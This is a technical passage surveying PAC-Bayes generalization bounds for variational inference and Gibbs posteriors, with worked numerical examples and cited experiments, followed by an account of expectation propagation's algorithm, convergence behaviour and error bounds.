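Masegosa shows that a distribution concentrated on the best single θ always minimizes expected log loss. It also gives the best averaged prediction if and only if no mixture of models predicts better than the best single model. This condition holds when the model is correct.

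To fix this, he subtracts a term for disagreement from the bound. For each example, the term is the variance of the predicted probability under q, divided by twice the square of the largest probability any θ gives that example. In the coin example, it is 0.16/1.62 = 0.099 for the equal mixture and zero for A alone. The bound on the mixture's expected log loss falls from 1.204 to 1.105, so the mixture now looks better than A, though the bound is still far above the mixture's true loss of 0.693.

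### Averaging several draws inside the loss

Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2022), in *PAC^m-Bayes*, get closer to the averaged predictor by changing one line of the VI objective. Standard VI draws m weight vectors from q and averages their log losses. The new objective first averages the m predicted probabilities and then takes the log:

average over examples and draws of −log((p(x|θ₁) + … + p(x|θₘ))/m) + KL(q‖π)/λ.

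With m = 1 this is ordinary VI. As m grows, the first term falls towards the averaged predictor's training loss, which is the objective Sheth and Khardon tried on topic models. For the equal mixture of coins, the expected value of the first term is 1.204 at m = 1, 0.949 at m = 2 and 0.729 at m = 10.

The proof treats the m draws as one large parameter and applies the usual PAC-Bayes argument with inverse temperature mλ. Since the draws are independent, the KL divergence is also m times as large, and dividing by mλ leaves KL(q‖π)/λ. For a loss with range B, Hoeffding's lemma bounds the remaining term, which corresponds to Ψ/λ, by mλB²/(8n). With λ = n, m = 10 and a range of 4, the bound is 20 nats. As m grows, the objective therefore gets closer to the quantity of interest, but its guarantee gets looser.

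In their first experiment, Morningstar and colleagues fitted a bell curve of fixed width to five points from a distribution with two wide peaks. The KL divergence of the Bayesian predictive distribution from the true distribution was 9.6 bits, and it would have been 10.0 bits even with infinite data. With the new objective, it was 0.38 bits in the limit of large m.

They then trained small neural networks on 10,000 examples in each of three regression tasks. The models assumed too little noise, constant noise where the noise varied, or one peak where the data had two. The table gives the KL divergence between the true predictive distribution and the learned one.

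| Task | Ordinary VI | Masegosa's objective | PAC^m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little noise | 46.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Varying noise | 20.33 | 1.16 | 0.03 |
| Two peaks | 14.21 | 11.57 | 0.15 |

Ordinary VI still did poorly on the two-peak task when q was a more flexible mixture of Gaussians. It scored 14.19, while PAC^m scored 0.63.

These tasks deliberately used wrong models, so they show how large the gain can be more than how large it usually is. With a correct two-peak likelihood, all the objectives worked well. In a more realistic test, the networks predicted the bottom half of an image from the top half. PAC^m improved as m grew, then levelled off or got worse as m approached the number of examples in each training batch. Morningstar and colleagues suggest that the growing remainder term or noisy gradients may be the cause.

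Practitioners reportedly sometimes get better predictions from Bayesian neural networks by raising λ above n. The bounds for λ = √n and λ = αn support the opposite adjustment.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 80 per cent happen 80 per cent of the time. None of the bounds in this section guarantees calibration. A limit on the 0-1 risk doesn't, since the 0-1 loss ignores the stated probabilities, and a limit on the log loss is only slightly more informative. Suppose one predictor always gives its chosen label a probability of 0.91 and is right 91 per cent of the time, while another always gives 0.99 and is right 94 per cent of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated and has a log loss of 0.303 nats. The second is wrong six times as often as its stated probability implies, but its log loss is 0.286 nats, so an upper bound of 0.31 nats would hold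 for both.

The bounds don't certify the posterior's uncertainty about the weights either. At n = 10,000, moving from λ = n to λ = √n makes every credible interval about ten times as wide, and in PAC-Bayes theory one chooses between the two by their effect on a risk bound. That is the wrong criterion for the medical statistician who wants to report how uncertain the effect of blood glucose is. Chérief-Abdellatif lists the role of PAC-Bayes in quantifying uncertainty as an open question.

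Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, recommend separate checks, such as counting how often new observations fall inside the predicted intervals, and note that Bayesian neural networks with approximate inference rely heavily on such tests. Conformal prediction, which sets the width of its intervals from the errors on held-out data, does guarantee, for finite samples, how often the intervals contain the outcome on average over inputs. It can therefore complement a PAC-Bayes certificate for the same predictor.

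## How tight the bounds are for approximate posteriors

A bound on the 0-1 risk is vacuous if it is 1 or more, since the risk never exceeds 1. A stricter standard is that the bound must be below the risk of guessing, which is 0.5 for two equally common classes and 0.9 for ten. Bounds for a linear classifier with 25 weights and 10,000 training examples easily meet both standards. Bounds for neural networks often don't, because the networks can have many more weights than training examples, and the KL divergence between two Gaussians with independent weights is a sum over the weights.

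Suppose a network has 400,000 weights, 60,000 training examples and a training error of 4 per cent. The binary-kl form can certify a risk of about 9 per cent only if the KL divergence between q and the prior is at most roughly 0.02 nats per example, or 1,200 nats in all. This is 0.003 nats per weight, enough to shift each weight's mean by 0.08 prior standard deviations or narrow its distribution by about 5 per cent, but not both.

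### Certificates for neural networks

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples. As Pitas (2019) describes in *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation*, they centred the prior at the network's random starting weights instead of at zero, then fitted the mean and variances of a Gaussian q by minimising a smooth version of the bound. They also made the task easier by merging the ten classes of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two. The method did not scale to larger problems. A year later Zhou and colleagues obtained bounds for ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, by compressing the network before bounding its risk. Their bounds were loose, and they applied to the compressed network, whose weights do not resemble the original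 ones.

Later work tightened the bounds by learning the prior from part of the data. The analyst fits the prior on the first part of the training set and computes the bound on the second. The proof still holds because the prior doesn't depend on the second part; q may depend on both parts. Suppose q has a training error of 0.02 and a KL divergence of 6,000 nats from a prior chosen without data. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the binary-kl form gives a bound of 0.151. If a prior fitted on half the data reduces the KL divergence to 300 nats, the bound falls to 0.047, even though it uses only 30,000 examples. According to Ujváry and colleagues, the bounds for neural networks are tight only on fairly simple data sets, such as MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and even there only with priors learned from data.

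### Sampling the Gibbs posterior

A certificate can be high because the bound is loose even for the Gibbs posterior G, or because q approximates G poorly, which adds the penalty derived earlier. Telling these causes apart requires computing the certificate for G itself. Ujváry and colleagues did this for small networks on three versions of MNIST. They used a data-independent Gaussian prior because the bounds are then loose and the effect of a better q is easier to see.

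They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample from G, with λ = n and a capped log loss. This method treats the weights as the position of a moving particle and steers it with the gradient of the loss, so it can make long moves that are still likely to be accepted. They estimated KL(G‖π) by thermodynamic integration, the area formula described earlier. They then put the 0-1 training error and the KL divergence into the binary-kl form, and did the same for a Gaussian fitted by mean-field VI. The table gives the results for 60,000 training images.

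| Task | Distribution | Test error | KL per example (nats) | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digit | Mean-field VI | 0.093 | 0.011 | 0.164 |
| Odd or even digit | Gibbs posterior | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.108 |
| Ten digits, 14 × 14 pixels | Mean-field VI | 0.131 | 0.014 | 0.238 |
| Ten digits, 14 × 14 pixels | Gibbs posterior | 0.072 | 0.038 | 0.186 |
| Ten digits, full size | Mean-field VI | 0.120 | 0.020 | 0.207 |
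| Ten digits, full size | Gibbs posterior | 0.069 | 0.033 | 0.176 |

The certificate for VI is higher than the one for the Gibbs posterior by 5.6 points on the first task, 5.2 on the second and 3.1 on the third. On the first task, it is about 12 points above the test error of the Gibbs posterior, with 5.6 of those points due to the approximation and the other 6.7 due to the bound.

VI gives a looser bound than the Gibbs posterior because its Gaussian makes almost twice as many errors, even though it has a much smaller KL divergence from the prior. A likely reason is that a Gaussian with independent weights can fit the data better only by narrowing the distributions of individual weights, which increases the KL divergence with each weight narrowed, while the Gibbs posterior can spread out along combinations of weights that do not change the predictions. The difference also grew with the amount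 of data. With half the images, it was 2.6 points on the odd-or-even task and 0.5 points on the full-size digits.

Every certificate in the table includes a margin for estimating the training error from a finite number of draws, between 1,000 and 3,000 here. With a margin that is valid only asymptotically, the certificates on the first task fall to 0.145 for VI and 0.070 for the Gibbs posterior, which widens the gap between them.

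The figures for the Gibbs posterior depend on assumptions about the Markov chains, so Ujváry and colleagues also computed a more cautious version. It assumes only that the sampled distribution is not much further from G than VI's Gaussian is. By the identity for J, this assumption bounds the sampled distribution's KL divergence from the prior in terms of the Gaussian's loss and KL divergence. The certificate on the first task rises to 0.118, still well below VI's 0.164. The lowest possible certificate may be lower than any of these, because G minimises a bound on the capped log loss, while the certificates are for the 0-1 loss.

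The oracle bounds of Alquier and colleagues are the same for VI and for the Gibbs posterior, which seems to suggest that VI does not loosen the bounds. Ujváry and colleagues respond that the result covers only binary linear classifiers, and that an algorithm may not find the best Gaussian.

### Why a mean-field Gaussian falls short

Pitas had reached a similar conclusion without sampling. He trained networks with two hidden layers on 50,000 images and examined the components of Dziugaite and Roy's result separately. For each choice of prior, he varied the temperature and the prior's width and plotted the resulting pairs of training error and complexity penalty, so that he could compare whole trade-offs instead of single numbers.

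On MNIST, moving the centre of the prior from zero to the random starting weights turned a vacuous bound into a non-vacuous one. The starting weights are a legitimate centre because they don't depend on the data, and the KL divergence then measures how far training moved the weights instead of how large they are. Fitting a separate variance for each weight by VI barely improved on a Gaussian with one shared variance. On CIFAR-10 every bound was vacuous, but the networks had overfitted badly, so the true gap between training and test error was large too.

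Pitas kept the mean of q at the trained weights, so the comparison concerns only the variances. He tested whether the lack of progress came from VI not converging or from the prior having the wrong variances. Near the trained weights the log loss is roughly quadratic, which gives formulas for the best variances of q and the prior. Choosing the prior's variances this way breaks the rule that the prior must not depend on the data, but it shows how much a better prior could help. Both explanations were partly right, but even the ideal mean-field bounds were far from the best possible. A Gaussian that included correlations between weights, based on an approximation to the curvature of the loss, gave better bounds when its training error was low or moderate.

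### Holding out a test set instead

The main objection to PAC-Bayes bounds is that a test set can bound the risk with little effort. The analyst trains on part of the data and measures the error on m held-out examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk is at most that error plus √(log(1/δ)/(2m)). At δ = 0.05 the added term is 0.039 for 1,000 held-out examples and 0.012 for 10,000. This method works for a single weight vector, an average over a posterior or any other predictor, and it needs neither a prior nor a KL divergence. On the odd-or-even MNIST task, the 10,000 test images would give risk bounds of about 0.105 for VI's Gaussian and 0.054 for the sampled posterior, compared with PAC-Bayes bounds of 0.164 and 0.108.

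The test-set bound is a special case of a PAC-Bayes bound. If the analyst fits the prior π on the first part of the data and sets q = π, then KL(q‖π) = 0. The best λ is then known in advance, and with it the linear form is exactly Hoeffding's bound for the held-out part. A PAC-Bayes bound with a learned prior can improve on this only by letting q change after seeing the held-out examples. With 1,000 such examples, changing q so that KL(q‖π) is 3 nats raises the added term from 0.039 to at least 0.055, so the change lowers the certificate only if it reduces the error on those examples by more than 1.6 percentage points. The natural comparison for a tight certificate with a learned prior is therefore a test-set bound with the same number of held-out examples.

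PAC-Bayes bounds allow every example to be used for both training and certification, which matters when there are few examples. On the diabetes data, with 532 people, the square-root form has an added term of 0.126 when q is 10 nats from the prior. Holding out 100 people for testing gives an added term of 0.122. The two guarantees are about equally loose, but the PAC-Bayes one leaves those 100 people available for training.

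The analyst can also use the bound to choose among any number of models, whereas choosing with a test set weakens the test set's guarantee. If the analyst picks the best of 1,000 predictors fixed in advance, using 1,000 held-out examples, the union bound raises the added term from 0.039 to 0.070. That correction is not enough if each new candidate depends on how earlier ones did on the test set.

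Lastly, the oracle bounds for VI relate its risk to the prior, the variational family and the sample size before any data are collected, whereas a test set measures how well a predictor performs without explaining why.

### Stability of the training algorithm

A PAC-Bayes bound does not depend on how the analyst found q. Wei and Khardon (2025) use that information in *Stability-based Generalization Bounds for Variational Inference*. They start by observing that if replacing one training example barely changes q, then that example cannot be responsible for much of q's low training error.

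Let q have mean m and standard deviations s, and let m′ and s′ be the values after training on a data set with one example replaced. If moving the weights by a distance t changes the loss by at most Lt, the average gap between risk and training error is at most

L × (average of |m − m′| + average of |s − s′|).

The two training runs use the same random choices, so their parameters differ only because of the replaced example. Stochastic gradient descent uses each example in only a small fraction of its steps. Wei and Khardon show that the difference in parameters is at most 1/n times a sum over all training steps. Each term is the product of the learning rate, the difference between the two examples' gradients, and a factor for how much later steps amplify a difference in parameters.

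For a fixed number of training steps, this bound shrinks like 1/n, while the square-root form of PAC-Bayes shrinks like 1/√n. The version for bounded losses, such as the 0-1 loss, contains the square root of the change in the standard deviations, so that term also shrinks only like 1/√n. Both versions of this bound grow with the number of training steps.

Wei and Khardon trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with VI at λ = 10n, with and without randomly cropped and flipped images, and with either the true labels or half of them random. The stability bound was non-vacuous in every setting except half-random labels without cropping and flipping, where the network overfitted badly. PAC-Bayes bounds were looser in all four settings, whether π was the algorithm's own prior or its starting point. The stability bound ranked the four gaps correctly, but the PAC-Bayes bounds did not reflect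 the benefit of cropping and flipping. Networks trained on the averaged predictor's loss had a larger gap than those trained with VI. The stability bound reflected this difference, while the PAC-Bayes bounds were nearly the same for both.

However, a stability bound cannot replace a certificate, because it bounds the average gap over training sets and gives no 1 − δ guarantee for the training set actually used. The experimental values are also estimates. The theorem requires the largest possible value of the amplification factor, but Wei and Khardon measured the factor by comparing pairs of training runs, and they drew the replacement examples from the test set. Their optimiser also used momentum, which the theorem's update rule does not include.

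The bound also limits the generalization gap, not the risk itself. The smallest gap of the four was for half-random labels with cropping and flipping, where the training error was about 0.5 and the test error was slightly higher.

### Certifying one predictor through another

Users usually want a guarantee for the network they trained or for an averaged prediction, not for a randomised predictor. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, get one by way of a simpler surrogate model that already has a tight bound. If the target errs on an input, then either the surrogate errs there too or the two disagree. Under 0-1 loss, therefore,

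risk of the target ≤ risk of the surrogate + probability that they disagree.

Unlabelled examples kept out of training are enough to estimate the second term, the probability that the two predictors disagree, because checking for disagreement requires no labels. Suppose the surrogate's risk is at most 0.08, and the two models disagree on 150 of 10,000 unlabelled examples. With δ = 0.05 for each part, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of disagreement by 0.027, so the target's risk is at most 0.107 with probability at least 0.90. The bound applies to any target architecture and has no term for the target's complexity.

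Bazinet and colleagues took surrogates from PAC-Bayes and from two other theories, one that bounds the risk of models that depend on few training examples and one that bounds the risk of models with a short description. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for targets ranging from a small convolutional network on MNIST to the language models DistilBERT and GPT-2 on product reviews. The disagreement term requires labelled examples for some losses, including those that are not Lipschitz.

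For an approximate posterior, the randomised predictor could serve as the surrogate and its averaged predictor as the target. The certificate would then increase by the rate at which the two disagree, whereas the general bound for a majority vote doubles it. If the extra examples have labels, a test-set bound is simpler and normally tighter, so the method is most useful where unlabelled data are plentiful and labels are expensive.

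### A prior over data sets

In October 2026, Vashishtha's *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* proposed a bound that does not depend on the number of weights. It puts the prior on the data distribution instead of on the weights. A Dirichlet process is a random probability distribution, and conditioning it on the training examples gives another Dirichlet process. Training a network on a distribution drawn from the original process gives the prior π over weights, and training on a draw from the conditioned process gives q. Applying the same procedure to two random objects cannot increase the KL divergence between them, so KL(q‖π) is at most the divergence between the two processes, however many weights the network has.

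Vashishtha reports bounds for six networks trained on the 60,000 MNIST images. The bound is 16.1 per cent for a linear classifier with 7,850 weights, and between 8.8 and 10.3 per cent for five larger networks with up to 4.2 million weights, whose test errors are between 0.8 and 2.6 per cent. An ordinary bound with Gaussian distributions over the weights rises from 45 to 947 per cent.

These numbers are not valid certificates. The proof requires the divergence between the two full processes, but Vashishtha's formula divides the input space into 256 cells and uses only the probability of each cell. This coarser divergence cannot be larger than the full one. With the uniform base distribution used in the experiments, the full divergence is infinite, because a draw from the second process gives positive probability to the exact training examples and a draw from the first does not. The theorem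 also allows any number of cells. With one cell the divergence is zero, so the bound would put every network's risk within 0.9 points of its training error, even for networks that have memorised random labels. In the reported results, the added term is 8.7 points for all six networks, whatever they learned. Even if the bounds were valid, the 10,000 test images would give a much tighter upper bound of about 2 per cent for the largest network.

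### What the prior explains

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) argues that a valid and tight bound does not necessarily explain why a predictor does well on new data. KL divergence stays the same if we relabel the predictors in both the prior and q, replacing each predictor by another according to a fixed one-to-one rule. The bound on the gap between risk and training error is then also unchanged, so it does not favor simple or sensible predictors. The paper shows that the same is true of other standard measures of complexity, and concludes that any preference for some predictors over others has to come from outside learning theory.

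The worked example with a KL divergence of 50 nats illustrates this. If we picked half of all possible inputs at random, before seeing the data, and reversed every classifier's answer on them, the resulting classifiers would be absurd. But q would still be 50 nats from the prior, and the square-root form would still limit the gap between training and test error to 0.054.

The training error rises from 0.05 to about 0.5, which raises the bound on the risk from 0.104 to about 0.55. The objection concerns only the gap, but the bound is the sum of the gap and the training error.

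That sum measures how well the prior suits the data. The smallest value of J, which is −(1/λ) log Z, is low only if the prior gives enough probability to predictors with a low training error. Reversing the labels while keeping the inputs fixed makes Z much smaller. Random labels have the same effect, which is why the bound for the memorising algorithm was no better than guessing. A low certificate is therefore evidence that the prior suits the source of the data.

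PAC-Bayes theory does not explain why a prior suits the data, and on this point the objection stands. In Pitas's experiments, a better centre for the prior made the bound on MNIST work, but the theory allows any other centre equally. The reason Gaussian noise around random starting weights suits handwritten digits must lie in the networks and the digits. Ebtekar and colleagues mention one partial answer, a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that in wide networks, functions that much narrower networks can also compute occupy disproportionately large regions of weight space. A spread-out prior over weights would then already favour simpler functions, but nobody yet knows how strong this effect is or what it implies for practical training methods.

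## How expectation propagation works and what is proved about its accuracy

Expectation propagation (EP) aims to match the exact posterior's mean and covariance and, unlike variational inference, does not minimise a PAC-Bayes bound. The theorems about EP therefore concern how close its approximation q is to that posterior.

### Replacing one site at a time

In the EP literature, a "site" is the factor that a training example contributes to the posterior. In logistic regression, site i is tᵢ(θ) = F(yᵢ θ·xᵢ). EP replaces each site with a Gaussian-shaped function gᵢ, and q is the normalised product π(θ) g₁(θ) ⋯ gₙ(θ). If the prior π is Gaussian, EP leaves it unchanged.

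A Gaussian is determined by its precision (one divided by the variance) and its shift (the mean times the precision). Multiplying two Gaussians adds their precisions and shifts, and dividing one by another subtracts them.

Thomas Minka introduced the algorithm. Minka (2001), in *Expectation Propagation for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, repeats these steps:

1. Choose a site i and divide q by gᵢ. The remaining Gaussian, called the cavity, stands for the prior and all the other examples.
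2. Multiply the cavity by the true site tᵢ. The result, the hybrid distribution, is not Gaussian.
3. Compute the mean and variance of the hybrid, and replace q with the Gaussian that has the same mean and variance.
4. Divide the new q by the cavity to get the new gᵢ.
5. Move on to the next site, and keep cycling through the sites until the replacements stop changing.

The Gaussian in step 3 minimises KL(hybrid‖q) over all Gaussians. For a linear classifier, each site depends on θ only through the single number θ·xᵢ, so the integrals are one-dimensional and the step takes little computation even with many weights.

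An older method, assumed-density filtering, goes through the examples only once. It gives the same result as the first pass of EP, and that result depends on the order of the examples. EP can correct early replacements in later passes. Minka reports that four or five passes are typically enough.

### One update with numbers

Minka's test case, the clutter problem, has a single unknown parameter θ in its simplest version. Half of the observations come from a Gaussian with mean θ and variance 1, and the other half are clutter from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 10. The observations are not labeled by source. The prior for θ has mean 0 and variance 100.

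Suppose EP is partway through its passes and comes to the observation y = 3. The table follows one full update.

| | Precision | Shift | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q before the update | 1.250 | 2.750 | 2.200 | 0.800 |
| Old replacement for the site | 0.250 | 0.750 | 3.000 | 4.000 |
| Cavity | 1.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 1.000 |
| Hybrid, and q after the update | 1.464 | 3.464 | 2.366 | 0.683 |
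| New replacement for the site | 0.464 | 1.464 | 3.155 | 2.155 |

The cavity row is the first row minus the second. To get the hybrid, we need the probability that y = 3 is a genuine observation. Under the cavity, a genuine observation has a Gaussian distribution with mean 2 and variance 2, whose density at 3 is 0.220. The clutter density at 3 is 0.080, so the probability is 0.220/(0.220 + 0.080) = 0.73.

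If the observation is genuine, combining it with the cavity gives a Gaussian with mean 2.5 and variance 0.5. If it is clutter, the cavity does not change. The hybrid mixes these two Gaussians with weights 0.73 and 0.27. Its mean is 2.366, and its variance is 0.73 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 1 = 0.634, plus 0.049 because the two means differ. Subtracting the cavity's precision and shift gives the last row.

If y = 3 had been the first observation, the cavity would have been the prior, and the probability only 0.32. This is why assumed-density filtering depends on the order of the data, and why returning to the observation later helps.

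An observation can also make q wider. With the same cavity and y = 6, the observation has a probability of 0.20 of being genuine, and the hybrid has a variance of 1.54, compared with 1 for the cavity. The new replacement then has a precision of −0.35, so it curves upwards and is not a probability distribution. This is harmless as long as the total precision of q and of every cavity stays positive, but the algorithm breaks down if any of these becomes negative. If every site is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards, the replacements never have negative precision. Logistic and probit sites are log-concave, but the clutter sites are not.

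### Fixed points

EP stops when no site update would change q. At this fixed point, q and all n hybrids have the same mean and covariance. Each hybrid contains one true site and n − 1 replacements, whereas the exact posterior contains all n true sites, so q need not have the posterior's mean and covariance. With a Gaussian prior and only one site, the hybrid is the posterior, and EP finds its exact mean and covariance in one update.

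Minka proves that a fixed point exists if the sites are bounded, as probabilities are. He shows that the fixed points correspond to the stationary points of a function that has to be minimised over one set of parameters and maximised over another. VI can lower J at every step, which makes its progress easy to check, but EP has no comparable quantity.

EP may have several fixed points. Dehaene and Barthelmé (2015), in *Expectation Propagation in the large-data limit*, ran EP on 20 observations from an equal mixture of two Gaussians with unknown means. Swapping the two means doesn't change the model, so the posterior has two matching peaks. EP had three fixed points, and the starting point determined which one it reached. Two each described a single peak, and the third covered both, with the correct overall mean and a covariance that was slightly too small.

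As this example shows, EP does not always cover every peak of the posterior. People often expect it to, because the forward divergence KL(posterior‖q) is large when q misses a region where the posterior has high probability. But EP minimises the forward divergence only for one hybrid at a time, not for the whole posterior. Dehaene and Barthelmé prove that EP has a separate fixed point for every sufficiently sharp and isolated peak.

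### Oscillation and damping

EP may also fail to reach a fixed point. In one of Minka's runs of the clutter problem, with 20 observations and a three-peaked posterior, the standard algorithm did not converge. He concluded that when EP fails to converge, it is usually because a Gaussian is a poor match for the posterior.

An example by Dehaene and Barthelmé shows that this is not always the reason. It has a Gaussian prior with variance 1 and five identical sites,

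t(θ) = 1/((1 + e^(5θ))(1 + e^(−5θ))),

which look almost Gaussian when plotted. EP has a fixed point that approximates the posterior well, but if it starts too far away it ends up jumping back and forth between two very poor approximations.

This happens because the logarithm of each site is nearly a straight line away from zero. Suppose q is centred at θ = 25. There, the logarithm of every site has a slope of −5 and almost no curvature, so each replacement gets a shift of −5 and a precision of 0. Only the prior contributes precision, so the new q has a mean of −25 and a variance of 1. By symmetry, the next round takes it back to 25. The exact posterior is centred at zero with a standard deviation of about 0.13.

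The usual remedy is damping, which moves a replacement only a fraction δ of the way to its new value. In the clutter example with δ = 0.5, the precision of the replacement would go from 0.250 to 0.357 instead of 0.464. Damping does not change the fixed points, because the full step is zero there. In the oscillating example, δ = 0.5 takes the five shifts from +5 to 0, which immediately centres q on the posterior.

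*Expectation propagation as a way of life* (2014) explains that damping helps with oscillation and invalid covariance matrices but slows convergence. The right amount varies by problem, and users often find it by testing. When K sites are updated in parallel, the damping factor δ may have to be small, which can make convergence intolerably slow if K is large. The paper reports good results from lowering δ gradually to 1/K over K iterations.

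So and Turner (2024) explain in *Fearless Stochasticity in Expectation Propagation* why damping alone does not guarantee convergence. EP's fixed points solve a problem with an inner minimisation over the site replacements and an outer maximisation over a further set of parameters. With the outer parameters fixed, a small enough damped step always makes progress on the inner problem. Heskes and Zoeter proved that a double-loop version of EP, which solves the inner problem fully before each outer step, converges. Their proof does not cover ordinary EP, which takes only one inner step before each outer step. The methods that are guaranteed to converge are also much slower, and Dehaene and Barthelmé knew of no such method as fast as EP.

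### Moments estimated by sampling

For some models, a formula or one-dimensional integral cannot give the moments of the hybrids. Random samples can provide estimates instead, but the noise biases the updates because EP works with precisions, which are inverse variances. Suppose a hybrid has a variance of 1 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The estimate is right on average, but the precisions computed from it are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33 instead of 1. Such errors build up over many updates.

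So and Turner show that EP's moment matching is equivalent to natural-gradient descent, which measures step lengths by how much the distribution changes. They use this to derive two new versions of EP. One takes its steps in precisions and shifts, which makes the updates unbiased. The other works with means and second moments. As its step size shrinks, its bias falls with the square of the step size, while its progress falls only in proportion. In ordinary EP, stronger damping reduces bias and progress by the same factor.

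Both versions remain stable with a single sample per update. On a noisy version of the clutter problem, 100 steps with one sample each made much more progress on the inner problem than one step with 100 samples. These results make EP easier to run on complicated models, but they don't show how close its fixed points are to the posterior.

### Error bounds for log-concave sites

Dehaene and Barthelmé (2016), in *Bounding errors of Expectation-Propagation*, give limits on that distance. They state the result for one unknown and treat the prior as one of the n sites. Let φᵢ = −log tᵢ. They assume two things about every site:

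- The second derivative of φᵢ is at least some κ > 0 everywhere, so each site is at least as sharply curved as a Gaussian with variance 1/κ. Such a site is strongly log-concave.
- The third to sixth derivatives of φᵢ are bounded by constants K₃ to K₆, so the curvature changes slowly.

Their Theorem 1 compares every fixed point of EP with the Laplace approximation, the Gaussian centred at the peak of the posterior. The table shows how fast the upper bounds on the errors shrink as n grows.

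| | EP | Laplace approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the mean | n⁻² | n⁻¹ |
| Relative error in the variance | n⁻¹ | n⁻¹ |
| Excess KL(posterior‖q) over the best Gaussian | n⁻² | n⁻¹ |

The variance row does not show that the constants differ. The Laplace approximation ignores two correction terms and evaluates the curvature at the posterior's peak instead of its mean. EP gets all of this right except for a term that depends on the posterior's skewness.

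The error in the Laplace approximation's mean is of order n⁻¹, which is the best possible order in general. For example, a gamma distribution with shape 100 and mean 1 has its peak at 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the Laplace approximation puts the centre a tenth of a standard deviation too low. This distribution does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, but it shows the size of the effect. In forward KL, the best Gaussian is only 0.0033 nats from the gamma distribution, and the Laplace approximation is only 0.0084 nats away.

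### The first step of the proof

The first step is to show that the posterior mean and EP's mean are both close to the peak of the posterior. Let ψ be the sum of the φᵢ, so the posterior is proportional to exp(−ψ).

Integration by parts shows that the average of the slope ψ′ under the posterior is exactly zero. If ψ′ were a straight line, its value at the mean μ would therefore be zero too. The third derivative of ψ is at most nK₃, so bending can change the value at μ by at most nK₃/2 times the variance. The Brascamp–Lieb inequality limits the variance of a strongly log-concave distribution to one over its smallest curvature, here 1/(nκ). Hence

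|ψ′(μ)| ≤ K₃/(2κ).

The slope is zero at the peak and changes by at least nκ per unit of distance, so μ is within K₃/(2nκ²) of the peak.

The same argument applies to each hybrid. The curvature of −log(hybrid i) is at least nκ, and its third derivative is at most K₃ because only one factor of the hybrid is non-Gaussian. At a fixed point, all the hybrids share EP's mean m, so the slope of −log(hybrid i) at m is at most K₃/(2nκ) in size. This slope is the sum of φᵢ′(m) and a slope from the cavity.

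Now add up these slopes over all n hybrids. Each site's replacement is missing from exactly one cavity, so the cavity slopes add up to n − 1 times the slope of −log q at m. That slope is zero, because m is the peak of the Gaussian q. What remains is

|ψ′(m)| ≤ K₃/(2κ),

so m is also within K₃/(2nκ²) of the peak. The two means therefore differ by at most order n⁻¹. The rest of the proof keeps one more term of the expansion, which shows that both means satisfy nearly the same equation, and this improves the order to n⁻². The sharing of means at a fixed point makes the cancellation possible.

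For example, if κ and K₃ are both 0.1, the posterior mean and EP's mean are each within 5/n of the peak. This bound is 0.05 with 100 sites and 0.0005 with 10,000. If the curvature is close to its minimum, the posterior's standard deviation is about 0.32 with 100 sites and 0.032 with 10,000. EP's advantage over the Laplace approximation therefore matters mostly for small data sets.

The theorem's main weakness is its first assumption, that the curvature of every site is at least some positive κ. In logistic regression, a site's curvature falls to zero as the predicted probability of the label approaches 0 or 1, so no such κ exists. Giving each site an equal share of a Gaussian prior with variance σ² makes κ = 1/(nσ²), but the bound K₃/(2nκ²) then becomes nK₃σ⁴/2, which grows with n. Dehaene and Barthelmé acknowledge that strongly log-concave likelihoods are rare and call their result a stepping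 stone. They expect the proof to extend to cases where only the posterior and the hybrids, rather than each site, are log-concave.

They also conjecture that EP has only one fixed point when all sites are log-concave. Their theorem does not depend on this conjecture, because it covers every fixed point.

### Newton's method with many examples

Dehaene and Barthelmé's large-data paper covers more realistic models, including logistic and probit regression with bounded inputs, and its results do not require the model to be correct. It analyses what happens to a single site when the cavity is very narrow.

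When the cavity is much more precise than the site, the hybrid is almost the same as the cavity, but the replacement, which is the difference between them, does not vanish. A narrow cavity covers only a small stretch of the site, where log t is nearly quadratic, so the replacement approaches the quadratic that matches log t in value, slope and curvature at the cavity mean. For a logistic site with a cavity mean of 0, the replacement's precision tends to 1/4 and its shift to 1/2 as the cavity becomes more precise.

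Adding up all the sites shows what one full round of EP does. If q has mean m, the new precision and mean are approximately

ψ″(m) and m − ψ′(m)/ψ″(m).

This is one step of Newton's method for finding the peak of the posterior. Newton's method is very fast near a peak, but it overshoots where the curvature is small and the slope is large. It does this in the oscillating example above, where it also jumps between 25 and −25.

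The paper then proves that, as the number of examples n grows, EP has a fixed point whose total variation distance from the posterior falls like 1/√n. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The result requires a fixed number of unknowns, sites whose log-derivatives are bounded, and a posterior that concentrates around a single value.

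The theorem covers only one fixed point. If the expected loss has several local minima, EP also has fixed points that remain very poor however much data there is. The proof shows that EP cannot leave a small region around the good solution once inside it, but not that EP converges there. Because the proof works by showing that EP approaches the Laplace approximation, it cannot show that EP is better than Laplace. The paper on error bounds does show this, but only under assumptions that logistic regression violates.

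The theorem also does not cover models in which the number of unknowns grows with the data, although EP works well on some of them. *Gaussian-Process Dynamics of Diagonal Expectation Propagation under Variance-Profile Gaussian Measurements* (2026) proves that, in one high-dimensional setting, EP's iterations stay close to an idealised version over a fixed number of steps.

### Empirical likelihood

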